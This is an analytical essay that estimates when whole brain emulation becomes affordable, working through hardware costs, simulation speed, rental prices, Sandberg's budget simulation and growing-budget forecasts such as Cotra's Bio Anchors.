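Private companies now spend even more on computers for AI. According to Tom's Hardware, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the plans Fortune reported in October 2026 total up to $740 billion for the year. Much of this pays for data centres. At $740 billion a year, the four companies spend the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's cost every two and a half weeks. A billion-dollar machine for brain emulation would be a small fraction of that spending, and one of these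 companies could lend it without building anything new.

But these companies expect to sell what their data centres produce, and an emulation project would have nothing comparable to sell for decades. According to the Congressional Research Service's comparison, both of the big government programmes answered a military or political threat, had one clear goal, and produced something the government itself wanted. In February 1944, leaders in Congress in effect gave the Manhattan Project a blank cheque while knowing almost nothing about it. Whole brain emulation has a fairly clear goal, but no government has treated its absence as a threat.

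Current funding specifically for brain emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work on it directly. The short companion to their report puts global funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades, using a narrow definition of the field. At that rate, the roadmap's billion dollars equals two years of funding for all basic neuroscience, and a true Manhattan Project equals almost 70 years.

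A project that starts small can still grow large. American spending on the Human Genome Project rose from $28 million in 1988 to $437 million a year by 2003. But the comparison with emulation is weaker than it first appears, because geneticists could already sequence DNA in 1988 and mainly needed to do it faster and more cheaply, while nobody has yet produced a validated emulation of even a worm.

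### What the Human Brain Project got for its money

The Human Brain Project is the closest thing to a test of the megaproject assumption. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. In 2013, the European Union chose it for a programme that promised €1 billion. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023), the project received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, and ended without simulating a whole human brain.

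In 2014, within a year of the project's start, its leaders cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest, and in early 2015 the board dissolved the three-person committee that ran the project. Later work concentrated on maps, software and shared computing services.

Much of that work was useful. Researchers combined three-dimensional maps of about 200 brain regions into an atlas, and built a model of part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion connections. Another group began a trial with 356 epilepsy patients to test whether personalised brain models can make surgery more successful. The European Commission's panel of independent experts concluded the project had made significant contributions to brain research and had a lasting effect on it, according to Helmholtz's *Successful Pioneering Work*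 (2024).

This is weaker evidence about a billion-dollar emulation project than it looks. The project received about 60% of the promised money, and the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* lists 155 participating institutions, an average of less than €4 million each over ten years. Very little of that could have gone to scanning a human brain in the detail that emulation needs. A better-funded project with one goal might have done better, but it could not have simulated a particular brain without a wiring diagram, and none existed.

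The project is stronger evidence about willingness to pay. The neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary, who was not involved, doubted that it would have won funding without such an extravagant goal. After missing that goal, it struggled to keep even its successful parts running. In March 2023 the Commission rejected a request for €38 million to continue EBRAINS, the project's platform of data and simulation tools, though it later invited the team to reapply. Scientists who ask a government for a billion to emulate a human brain will now have to explain what has changed since this project missed its goal.

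### Research that money can't hurry

More money can buy more microscopes to run in parallel, but much of the research has to happen in order. Schons expects projects to go from a small animal to a mouse and only then to a human, because each stage shows what data the next one must collect. If a project scans a human brain and later discovers that it needed to record another kind of molecule, it cannot scan that brain again, because the first scan destroyed it.

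Individual experiments are slow too. A team from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google needed five years and hundreds of attempts to record the activity of 70,000 neurons in a single young zebrafish and then scan the same brain. The work has cost more than $10 million. Schons thinks AI will speed up some steps greatly, but he doubts that these gains will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another and on the chemistry of living tissue.

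A very large budget can slow learning down. Fairhall (2021), in *In Silico*, argues that big neuroscience projects have to fix many details of their experiments early so that everyone collects comparable data, which makes it hard to change course after a surprising result or adopt better instruments. She also says neuroscientists do not agree on any one dataset that would transform the field, and she would rather fund shared observatories where many laboratories could propose experiments. A megaproject that ordered thousands of microscopes this year might be stuck with them when a better method appeared.

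This limits how many years a bigger computer budget can save. On the commodity trend, a level 5 computer costs $22 billion in 2040 and $1 billion in 2049. If the scan and the neuroscience are ready in 2048, the first emulation arrives in 2049 with a $1 billion computer budget and in 2048 with a $22 billion one, so the extra $21 billion saves about a year instead of 8.5. If the research takes until 2068, the low end of Schons's error range, the extra money saves no time, and by then the same computer costs about $1 million.

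## Running speed and hourly cost

Nearly every date so far has been for an emulation that runs in real time. A slower emulation needs fewer operations per second, so a project can start sooner or with less money. A forecaster therefore has to choose a speed, as well as a budget and a level of detail, to calculate an arrival date.

### Trading speed for money

Running an emulation s times slower than real time divides the processing requirement by s. In the date formula, this has the same effect as multiplying the budget by s:

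**years gained = D × log₁₀ s**

where D is again the decade time. Running 1,000 times slower brings the date forward by three decade times, exactly as much as raising the budget from $1 million to $1 billion. The simulated body and surroundings slow down by the same factor, as Sandberg and Bostrom note, so they need less computing too.

Memory does not follow this rule, because the computer has to hold the state of every part of the brain however slowly the emulation runs. The table shows the dates for level 5 and a budget of $1 million, calculated with the roadmap's formulas and rounded down.

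| Speed | Clock time per simulated second | Processing, commodity trend | Processing, supercomputer trend | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | 1 second | 2068 | 2041 | 2019 |
| 10 times slower | 10 seconds | 2061 | 2037 | 2019 |
| 100 times slower | 100 seconds | 2055 | 2033 | 2019 |
| 1,000 times slower | 17 minutes | 2049 | 2030 | 2019 |
| 1 million times slower | 12 days | 2030 | 2019 | 2019 |

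In the last row, the supercomputer trend makes processing affordable a few months before memory, so slowing down any further would gain nothing.

At 2026 prices, memory becomes the limit much sooner. The 10,000 terabytes for level 5 cost $50 million at $5 per gigabyte. A project with $1 million could run the emulation only if it kept most of the data on disks or other slow storage. A project with $100 million could spend half on memory and half on B200 chips, which would provide about 9.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic. Its emulation would run about 107,000 times slower than real time, taking about 30 hours to simulate one second.

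How fast an emulation needs to run depends on its purpose. A simulated minute is long enough to test whether the emulation recognises a face, and takes 17 hours at 1,000 times slower than real time. At the same speed, testing whether it still remembers the face the next day takes 2.7 years. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, point out that learning unfolds over seconds or longer and that many brain disorders develop over weeks and months. To study these processes, they would ideally like simulations much faster than real time.

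Sandberg and Bostrom expected even early emulations to run close to real time. Most of the simulations they surveyed ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than biology, but they attributed this to research teams choosing a model size to suit their computer and how long they are willing to wait. An emulation team has less choice because the brain it has scanned has a fixed size. If the computer is too small, the team has to accept a slower run.

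Ignoring a simulation's speed can also distort an estimate of the computing required. The roadmap describes a 2006 simulation of 22 million neurons, each divided into six compartments, with 11 billion connections. It divides the computer's 11.5 trillion FLOPS by the number of connections to get 1,045 FLOPS per connection. But the computer took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second. Running in real time would have required about 6.2 million FLOPS per connection, or about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPS for 10¹⁵ connections, which is close to the roadmap's figure for level 5.

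### A brain-sized run on 27 processors

In October 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich finished simulating one second of activity in a model with 10¹¹ neurons and almost 10¹⁵ connections, roughly as many as in a human brain. He used a Beowulf cluster, a network of ordinary computers, with 27 3-gigahertz processors. He reports in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* that the run took 50 days, which is about 4.3 million times slower than real time (the roadmap gives 4.2 million).

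Storing that many connections at the roadmap's eight bytes each would take 8,000 terabytes, far more than 27 processors could hold. Izhikevich's program instead generated the connections whenever it needed them. A program can do this when the wiring comes from a rule plus random choices, because a random-number generator restarted from the same point produces the same numbers again.

The run fits the roadmap's estimates well. Twenty-seven processors at 3 billion cycles a second complete 3.5 × 10¹⁷ cycles in 50 days. If each cycle did about one useful operation, the model would have needed 3.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS to run in real time, about a third of the printed requirement for level 4. On the commodity trend, a 4.3-million-fold slowdown makes the level 4 date for a million dollars 42 years earlier, moving it from 2042 to 2000.

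So a very slow run can come decades before a real-time one. Regenerating the connections can get around the memory limit for some models, but not for an emulation. No short rule generates the wiring of a particular person's brain, which depends on a lifetime of experience, so the computer has to store that wiring and every change that learning makes to it. Izhikevich's model avoided this storage because it did not learn. In a passage quoted in *large brain simulations*, he and his colleagues Joseph Gally and Gerald Edelman describe it as a simplified version of a smaller model that did include learning. They present the run as a benchmark of the resources that brain-sized models need.

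### A faster run on 14,000 GPUs

A group at Fudan University in Shanghai later ran a brain-sized model tens of thousands of times faster. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion connections on 14,012 GPUs. (The journal version appeared in 2024.) The time they needed for one simulated second depended on how often the neurons fired:

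- 65 seconds at an average of 7 times a second;
- 78.8 seconds at 15 times a second;
- 118.8 seconds at 30 times a second.

Schons gives the speed as 1/120 of real time, the result for the highest firing rate. Human neurons at rest typically fire 0.5 to 4 times a second in recordings cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, so 1/65 is a fairer figure. If the trend between the two lowest firing rates continues downwards, a network whose neurons fire once a second would still take about 55 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

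Each GPU's memory determined how many neurons it could hold. With 16 gigabytes per GPU, the whole system had 224 terabytes, or less than five bytes per connection. To fit the model in memory, the team gave each neuron an average of about 560 connections, although a real neuron can have as many as 10,000.

Memory access and communication between GPUs, not arithmetic, made the run slow. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this with scaling experiments in *Digital Twin Brain*, another paper on the same system. They therefore placed neurons that exchange many signals on the same GPU where possible, and passed messages between distant groups through intermediate GPUs. This placement cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to half.

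Wang and Aimone calculate that the run included about a tenth of the brain's connections and used about a tenth of an exascale machine. They conclude that today's largest computers are roughly big enough to model every connection. This is reasonable for a slow emulation. However, the run was at least 65 times slower than real time, and by their own estimate of 10¹⁵ connections, it included closer to a twentieth of the total. Correcting for both gives about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPS for a real-time run, more than a hundred times the roadmap's level 4 figure. The 2019 K computer simulation leads to almost the same number.

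Even that assumes the extra GPUs would all speed up the work. They might not, because more GPUs have more messages to exchange before each step can finish. Slowing an emulation down does reliably reduce the hardware it needs.

Lu and colleagues based their model on a brain scan of one co-author, but the model is not an emulation of him. The scan divided his brain into about 24,000 blocks, and a typical block of cortex in the model contains more than 800,000 neurons. The scan showed the likely strength of the links between blocks, but not their direction. The team chose the connections between individual neurons at random to fit these block-level averages. The model also leaves out learning and the delays in signals between neurons.

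The team adjusted the model until its simulated blood-oxygen signals matched those from the author's scans, reaching an average correlation of 0.93 at rest. They fitted a smaller model with 200 million neurons, then sampled the large model's parameters from the results. When the author looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were, the average correlation across the brain fell to 0.53. The model's activity predicted his ratings moderately well, with a correlation of 0.575 over 30 trials. The blood-oxygen signals are averaged over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so they cannot show whether any single neuron behaves like the original.

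### Buying and renting

A project that buys its computer must pay the full price at the start, while one that rents pays only for the hours it uses, so a small budget can cover a short run on a very large machine. Public supercomputers work similarly, except that projects usually have to compete for time on them.

Running an emulation more slowly can reduce the number of chips a buyer needs, but it doesn't reduce what a renter pays per simulated hour. An emulation that runs 1,000 times slower on a thousandth of the chips costs a thousandth as much per clock hour. Each simulated hour takes 1,000 clock hours, so its cost stays the same. If the project needs all the chips for their memory, running more slowly makes each simulated hour more expensive.

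Zanichelli and colleagues consider a simulation of a human brain in which each neuron has five compartments, a level of detail between the roadmap's levels 4 and 5. The simulation updates each of the brain's 170 trillion connections 10,000 times per simulated second, using about eight operations per update. Running it in real time, including the neurons' own calculations, would take 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS. An Nvidia H100 provides 67 trillion FLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic, so the simulation would need about 209,000 of them. At a typical rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $418,000 an hour.

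Most of those updates are unnecessary, since a connection does nothing until a signal arrives. A program can skip the quiet periods and calculate in one step how the connection has changed since the last signal. This takes about 100 operations per signal instead of 80,000 per second. The neurons still need regular updates, and sorting and delivering signals takes time, so the saving for the whole brain is probably between tenfold and fiftyfold. Sandberg and Bostrom were less hopeful, because they calculated that a neuron with 10,000 connections receives signals so often that skipping ahead saves almost nothing. That argument holds for the neurons, but each connection is still idle most of the time.

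After this saving, memory becomes the main limit:

1. At 16 bytes per connection, 170 trillion connections take 2,700 terabytes.
2. Adding the information needed for learning roughly doubles this.
3. Storing some numbers in 16 bits reduces the total to about 3,500 terabytes.
4. Leaving out the weakest connections might reduce it to between 1,000 and 2,000, although nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model.

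An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing 1,000 to 3,500 terabytes would take roughly 10,000 to 40,000 chips. Renting 20,000 chips, a middle figure, costs $40,000 an hour. That chip count is slightly low, since 2,000 terabytes would fill 25,000 chips, which cost $50,000 an hour to rent.

The estimate is less reliable than this range suggests, because the chips must also read and write their memory fast enough. If each signal involves 64 bytes and neurons fire once a second, the chips must move about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ bytes a second to simulate the connections. 3,600 H100s could handle that with their memory running at full speed. Scattered reads and writes typically reach only 10% to 30% of full speed, which raises the number of chips to between 12,000 and 36,000. If neurons fired four times a second, the number would be four times higher, and memory speed would determine how many chips were needed.

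Schons also estimates 20,000 GPUs for the simplest possible neurons, although his estimate includes no saving from skipped updates. The estimates match because of how much GPU memory he allows, 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes, which would fill about 12,500 to 37,500 H100s.

### From $40,000 an hour to a wage

A senior professional costs an employer about $200 an hour, so the rented emulation costs 200 times as much. Closing that gap takes 2.3 tenfold improvements. If each tenfold improvement takes 5.8 to 8.5 years, the rent would fall to $200 an hour between 2040 and 2046. It would match the cost of a $50-an-hour worker between 2043 and 2051.

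These decade times are for processing power, but memory determines how many chips this emulation needs. Memory per dollar on Nvidia's datacenter GPUs has taken about 27 years to grow tenfold at its recent rate. If that rate continued, the cost of an hour of emulation would not fall to $200 until 2089. Cheaper types of memory, or a way to store the emulated brain in less memory, could make the wait much shorter.

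Running the emulation faster could also lower the hourly cost. A fleet chosen for its memory has processing power to spare, and might run the emulation at up to five times real time. Each hour of the emulated person's work would then cost $8,000. Going much faster is difficult because the model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips have to exchange signals between steps. At ten times real time, they would have 10 microseconds per step, less than the neurons' calculations alone would take. Even five times real time is optimistic, since no brain-sized simulation has yet come close to real time.

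Buying the fleet would cost about $600 million at $30,000 per chip, or $23,000 an hour over three years of continuous use. Renting would cost $40,000 an hour, but that also covers networking, electricity, buildings and the owner's profit. On the chip price alone, a buyer would break even after 15,000 hours, or about 21 months, so buying makes sense only for a project that expects to run for years.

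Renting makes a short test affordable much sooner than buying. A million dollars rents the fleet for 25 hours, enough for about a day of emulated life in real time, assuming a cloud company would rent out 20,000 closely linked chips for a single day. To buy the same hardware for a million dollars, a project would have to wait for its price to fall 600-fold, which takes 16 to 24 years at the same decade times.

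Electricity is a separate obstacle to matching wages. Twenty thousand H100s draw about 14 megawatts, which costs $1,400 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, before cooling. Even if the chips were free, this emulation would cost seven times as much as the $200-an-hour worker. It could compete only after computers also became much more energy-efficient.

### Hourly prices from $3 to $1 trillion

In 2015, Grace estimated that one FLOPS cost about 10⁻¹³ dollars an hour, which is her purchase price of $3 per billion FLOPS spread over three years of continuous use. Multiplying this by different estimates of the processing power the brain requires gave prices from $3 an hour to $1 trillion an hour. The last column gives the price of renting the same processing power on H100s in 2026, at $2 per chip per hour.

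| Estimate of the requirement | FLOPS | Grace, 2015 | H100 rental, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 an hour | $0.90 an hour |
| Kurzweil, functional simulation | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | $300 |
| Level 4 | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Level 5 | 10²² | $1 billion | $300 million |
| Level 6 | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | $300 billion |

The highest price is more than 300 billion times the lowest. At Grace's assumed decade time of four years, that spread shifts the arrival date by 46 years, more than any choice of budget or running speed discussed so far.

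Prices have fallen much more slowly than she expected. A tenfold fall every four years would make them more than 500 times lower by 2026, but the H100 rental price is only about 70% below her estimate. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the rent includes electricity, networking and profit. Consumer graphics cards come much closer to her forecast. An RTX 5090 bought at its launch price and run for three years costs about 13 cents an hour including electricity, or 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ dollars per FLOPS-hour, almost 80 times less than her 2015 figure. But each card has only 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding 2,000 terabytes would take more than 60,000 of them.

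The hourly prices for the two finest levels are only theoretical calculations. A real-time level 5 run would take about 150 million H100s, ten times the stock that Epoch AI estimates AI companies and cloud providers have installed, so nobody could rent that many in 2026 at any price.

### Three dates for the same brain

"The year when we can afford to run a brain" may refer to the first slow run, the first real-time run, or the first run that costs less than a person's work. The table below gives all three for level 5. It assumes a budget of $1 billion for the first two and treats the million-dollar machine as the point where emulations begin to compete with workers. The last column starts from the price of B200 chips in 2026 and uses decade times of 5.8 to 8.5 years.

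| Kind of arrival | Computer budget | Commodity trend | Supercomputer trend | From 2026 chip prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run, 1,000 times slower than real time | $1 billion | 2030 | 2019 | 2031–2033 |
| First run in real time | $1 billion | 2049 | 2030 | 2048–2058 |
| First run cheaper than a person | $1 million | 2068 | 2041 | 2065–2084 |

On each of the roadmap's trends, each date is three decade times (the time computing takes to improve tenfold) after the previous one, because the second row requires 1,000 times the speed of the first and the third allows a thousandth of the second's budget. The first and last dates are 38 years apart on the commodity trend and 22 years apart on the supercomputer trend, though the brain and level of detail are the same in every row.

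The predicted date for a slow run on a supercomputer has passed without the prediction coming true. In 2026, a billion dollars buys about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, so a level 5 emulation would run about 5,300 times slower than real time. The budgets of both billion-dollar projects easily cover the memory they need, but the million-dollar machine needs 50 times as much memory as a million dollars buys in 2026. If the price of memory falls tenfold every 27 years, a million dollars will not buy enough until about 2072.

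Forecasts that seem to disagree may be about different rows. The roadmap's million-dollar dates belong in the last row. Igarashi and colleagues predicted in 2019 that the next supercomputers would handle a human-sized cortex, meaning that the model would fit and run. That prediction is closest to the first row.

All three dates merge if the scan is finished only after the million-dollar machine becomes affordable.

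## The budget as a range or a growing sum

The dates so far are based on a single fixed budget. A forecaster who doesn't know how much a project will spend can use a range of budgets, which gives a range of dates. One who expects funding to rise can let the budget grow over time, as the price of the top supercomputers has tended to do.

### Sandberg's random budgets

Sandberg took the first approach in his 2014 simulation. For each of 100,000 possible futures, his program draws these quantities at random:

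- a level of detail, centred near level 5 with a spread of about one level, which sets the computing requirement C;
- a computing budget B between $1 million and $1 billion;
- a curve M(t) for the computing power that a dollar buys in year t, fitted to a random resampling of past prices;
- the year when large-scale scanning research begins, at most 30 years away, and the time that scanning and neuroscience then take.

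The hardware date is the first year in which M(t) × B reaches C, though emulation may come later if scanning or neuroscience is not ready by then.

The budget is drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a project is as likely to have $1–10 million as $100 million to $1 billion. Half the projects have less than about $32 million. Drawing evenly in dollars would have given 90% of them more than $100 million and raised the median budget to $500 million. With a decade time of 6.4 years, that higher median would bring the typical hardware date forward by almost 8 years.

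On the roadmap's commodity trend, a level 5 emulation arrives in 2068 with the smallest budget, around 2059 with the middle one and in 2049 with the largest.

The median arrival date in the simulation is 2064. A quarter of the dates fall before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Only 2.4% fall before 2040.

These dates cover only the futures in which an emulation arrives. If we also count the 20% in which computing power levels off too soon, about 40% of all futures have an emulation by 2064 and 60% by 2080, so the halfway point is in the early 2070s. Earlier versions of the simulation, which used price data from Nordhaus, produced an emulation in fewer than half of futures, because in 51% the hardware never became good enough. Their median of 2059 looks more optimistic, but it leaves out the futures without an emulation.

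### An exponential trend gives 2115

Sandberg's main results use S-shaped curves for computing power per dollar. In an appendix, he replaces them with exponentials, which never flatten. The median arrival date moves to 2115, with quartiles of 2101 and 2129.

Removing the limit on progress delays the date by 51 years because a plain exponential has only one growth rate, so it follows the slow long-run average. An S-curve can follow the faster improvement after 2000 and flatten later. With the slower trend, hardware is nearly always the last requirement to be met, so a larger budget would bring most of the dates forward.

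The dates may also be wrong because of an error in units. Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS, which he describes as roughly the level of the proteome, the brain's full set of proteins. That is about ten million times higher than the 10²⁶ FLOPS that Sandberg and Bostrom give for the same level in their roadmap. If the program read the roadmap's FLOPS as MIPS, it required computers a million times too powerful, and its hardware dates are too late.

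Two rough checks, both for level 5 and the middle budget, point in opposite directions:

- **The exponential median.** In 2007 a dollar bought about 1 MIPS. To reach the requirement in 2115, MIPS per dollar would have to grow tenfold every 12.7 years if the units are right, or every 7.4 years if they are wrong. The roadmap's range for this decade time is 3.5 to 8.7 years, which suggests an error.
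- **The Nordhaus version.** The middle budget in 2100 buys about 2 × 10¹⁶ MIPS on the median curve. That is twice the correct requirement, which fits a failure rate of about half. With the wrong units, far more futures would have failed.

Sandberg changed the price data between these versions, so a mistake could have entered then, but this is only a guess.

### How much the budget range matters

The budget range is a small part of the uncertainty. Numbers drawn evenly from a range have a standard deviation equal to the width of the range divided by √12. The budgets cover three orders of magnitude, so their standard deviation is 3 / √12, or 0.87 orders. Computing needs differ by much more from one level of detail to the next, with four orders between levels 4 and 5 and three between levels 5 and 6.

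If one level of detail is 3.5 orders of magnitude, the combined standard deviation is √(3.5² + 0.87²), or 3.6 orders of magnitude. Giving every project the same $32 million would reduce it only to 3.5. At a decade time of 6.4 years, the budget draw spreads the hardware dates by about 5.5 years, and the level of detail spreads them by about 22 years.

The hardware trend is even more uncertain. By 2100, the 90% range for computing power per dollar runs from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3.0 × 10⁴⁶ MIPS, a span of 37 orders of magnitude.

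The budget has even less influence on when a working emulation arrives, because hardware is the last requirement to be met in only 56% of cases. In the rest, more money for hardware would not make the emulation arrive sooner. But a funder can choose the budget, unlike the necessary level of detail, which depends on the brain.

### Copies per million dollars

The budget matters more for what Sandberg calls overshoot, the number of emulations that a million dollars could run when the first one arrives. If that happens in year T, the number is

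**N = 1,000,000 × M(T) / C**

When hardware comes last, the project starts as soon as its budget covers the requirement, so M(T) × B equals C. Substituting that into the formula gives N = 1,000,000 / B. A budget of $1 million gives N = 1, and a budget of $1 billion gives N = 0.001. The brain's computing requirement and the speed of hardware progress both cancel out, so overshoot in these futures depends only on the budget the program drew.

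If the research finishes later than the hardware, N grows tenfold for every decade time of delay. Suppose a project has $1 billion and its scan is ready 30 years after the computer becomes affordable. With a decade time of 6.4 years, $1 million would then pay for about 49 copies. Longer delays and simpler brains can give enormous numbers. In the top tenth of Sandberg's results for futures where hardware is not the last part to arrive, overshoot reaches 10¹⁶, more than a million copies for every person now alive.

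A more recent estimate falls near the bottom of the hardware-limited range. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, which would cost $300 million to $1.2 billion at $30,000 each. A million dollars would then buy enough chips to run about 0.0008 to 0.003 of an emulation in real time.

### What the simulated budget leaves out

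Sandberg's budget covers only computing. He suggests adding a budget for scanning in a later version, but in this one a scan takes time and costs nothing. This omission is large, because at the prices Schons reports, proofreading a single mouse brain by hand would cost at least seven times the largest computing budget in the simulation.

Sandberg also chose the range of budgets himself and thought data on real research funding would improve it. The model assumes that every project would wait for real-time hardware, even one that would accept a slower run. It also assumes that scientists can eventually turn a scan into a working emulation. Sandberg says readers should be very skeptical of the model's predictions.

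Later accounts omit some of this caution. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, attribute the estimate of a 50% chance by 2064 to the 2008 roadmap, but it comes from the 2014 simulation. The roadmap's processing dates assume a fixed budget and level of detail, while the 2064 estimate depends on random draws for both, and on Sandberg's guesses about scanning and neuroscience.

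### When the budget grows every year

In Sandberg's simulation, a project keeps the same budget however long it waits. Suppose instead that the budget starts at B₀ and grows by g orders of magnitude a year. Cheaper computing adds 1/D orders of magnitude a year to what the project can buy, and the extra money adds g. As with the speed of top supercomputers, the two rates add up, so the project's computing power grows tenfold in

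**combined decade time = 1 / (1/D + g)**

years. This replaces D in the original date formula, with B₀ as the budget. The growth has to be in real terms if D comes from prices adjusted for inflation.

Take the roadmap's commodity trend and a budget that doubles every two years:

1. With D = 6.4, cheaper computing adds 1 / 6.4 = 0.156 orders of magnitude a year.
2. Doubling every two years adds log₁₀(2) / 2 = 0.151 orders a year.
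3. Together they add 0.307, so the combined decade time is 1 / 0.307, or about 3.26 years.

In 2007, a project with a budget of $1 million needed 9.63 tenfold improvements to reach a level 5 emulation. At 3.26 years each, these take 31.4 years, which moves the date from 2068 to 2038. By then, the project is spending about $53 billion on its computer. A project with a constant budget of $53 billion would also reach level 5 in 2038, because a project only has to be able to afford the computer in the year it buys it.

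Growth also makes the date less sensitive to hardware progress. If a million-dollar budget doubles every two years from 2026, the range of level 5 dates based on 2026 chip prices narrows from 2065–2084 to about 2047–2052. By then, the budget has reached $1.4–6 billion. The forecast therefore depends less on chip prices and more on a long series of funding decisions.

### Cotra's spending path

The best-known forecast with a growing budget is about AI, not brain emulation. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Her report, known as *Bio Anchors*, used several comparisons with biology to estimate the computing required, without assuming that anyone would copy a particular brain.

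Her spending figures are for the computing used in the most expensive single training run. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, sets out how Cotra arrived at them:

1. Spending reaches $1 billion by 2025, which from 2020 meant doubling about every six months.
2. The largest technology companies held roughly $50–100 billion or more in cash and were worth close to $1 trillion each. Cotra thought one might borrow 10% to 50% of its value, so a project could spend hundreds of billions by 2040.
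3. The whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as the computing for its final run, which leaves about $100 billion for that run in 2040.
4. Growth then slows until spending reaches 1% of the output of the largest national economy, after which it grows with that economy at about 3% a year.

Cotra describes spending as doubling about every two years from 2025 to 2040. A hundredfold rise over those 15 years is slightly slower, with spending doubling every 2.26 years. Hadshar uses a doubling time of 2.5 years for the period after 2025.

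In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, even though, after a fall in technology shares, she thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was slightly less likely than before.

In a forecasting tournament that year, superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, expected spending to grow much more slowly. They expected the largest AI experiment to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, and their forecasts for later years imply that spending would double every 8.4 years. When Hadshar put their median forecasts into Cotra's model, the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. Of the inputs she compared, spending growth contributed most to the difference.

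Cotra's spending path has held up better than the superforecasters' figure of $35 million. By 2023, estimates from Epoch AI already showed that figure was too low. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) judges Cotra "pretty close" on both spending and the price of computing. She greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed for training. She expected about 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%.

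A later model from Open Philanthropy likewise treats better software as a third source of growth, alongside cheaper hardware and higher spending. Steady software progress adds a third term to the formula 1/D + g. Emulation software has less scope for such improvement because it has to reproduce the brain's own workings. Skipping updates to idle connections would save a lot of computing, but a project can make that saving only once.

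Emulation dates also depend heavily on how spending changes over time. The next table applies four budget growth rates to a level 5 project with $1 million in 2007, using a decade time of 6.4 years for computing and dropping fractions of a year. The rates are only illustrative, since none of these forecasters was predicting the budget of an emulation project.

| Growth of the budget | Combined decade time | Level 5 | Budget on arrival |
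|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 years | 2068 | $1 million |
| 3% a year, like the economy | 5.9 years | 2063 | $5.4 million |
| Doubles every 8.4 years (superforecasters) | 5.2 years | 2057 | $63 million |
| Doubles every 2.5 years (Cotra, as used by Hadshar) | 3.6 years | 2041 | $16 billion |
| Doubles every 2 years | 3.3 years | 2038 | $53 billion |

### Where growth has to stop

A budget that doubles every two years grows about 41% a year. An economy that grows 3% a year cannot support that for long, however small the budget is at first. *AI and Compute* (2022), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, extended the trend in the computing used to train AI and compared its cost with economic output. It found that the trend would become unaffordable before the end of the decade, even if computing per dollar doubled every two years.

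Cotra based her ceiling of 1% on the Manhattan Project and Apollo. She estimated that the Manhattan Project took 1.7% of a year's output, spread over five years, and that Apollo took 3.6% over its four peak years. The Apollo figure looks too high, since the program's most expensive year took only 0.4% of US output and four years could have taken at most about 1.6%. Her ceiling for a single training run is therefore well above what either project took in a year. She assumed that companies would expect an enormous return.

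A ceiling affects the date only if the budget reaches it before the hardware becomes affordable. If it does, and the ceiling is a fixed sum, the date is the same as if the project had that sum from the start. The next table shows how ceilings affect the project whose budget doubles every two years from $1 million in 2007. The ceilings are in 2007 dollars, and 1% of US output was about $145 billion that year.

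| Ceiling on the computer budget | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (no growth) | 2068 | 2087 |
| $1 billion | 2049 | 2068 |
| $22 billion | 2040 | 2060 |
| 1% of US output, growing 3% a year | 2038 | 2051 |
| None | 2038 | 2048 |

Without a ceiling, the level 6 date depends on someone paying about $1.6 trillion for one computer. If the ceiling is 1% of US output, the budget reaches it in 2044. The combined decade time then rises from 3.3 to 5.9 years, and level 6 arrives three years later than it would without the ceiling. A ceiling of $1 billion delays level 6 by 20 years, and the budget's rapid growth before it reaches that ceiling has no effect on the date.

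Spending on emulation has not followed this path. A computer budget of $1 million in 2007 that doubled every two years would have reached almost $1 billion by the end of 2026, many times what the whole field now receives in a year.
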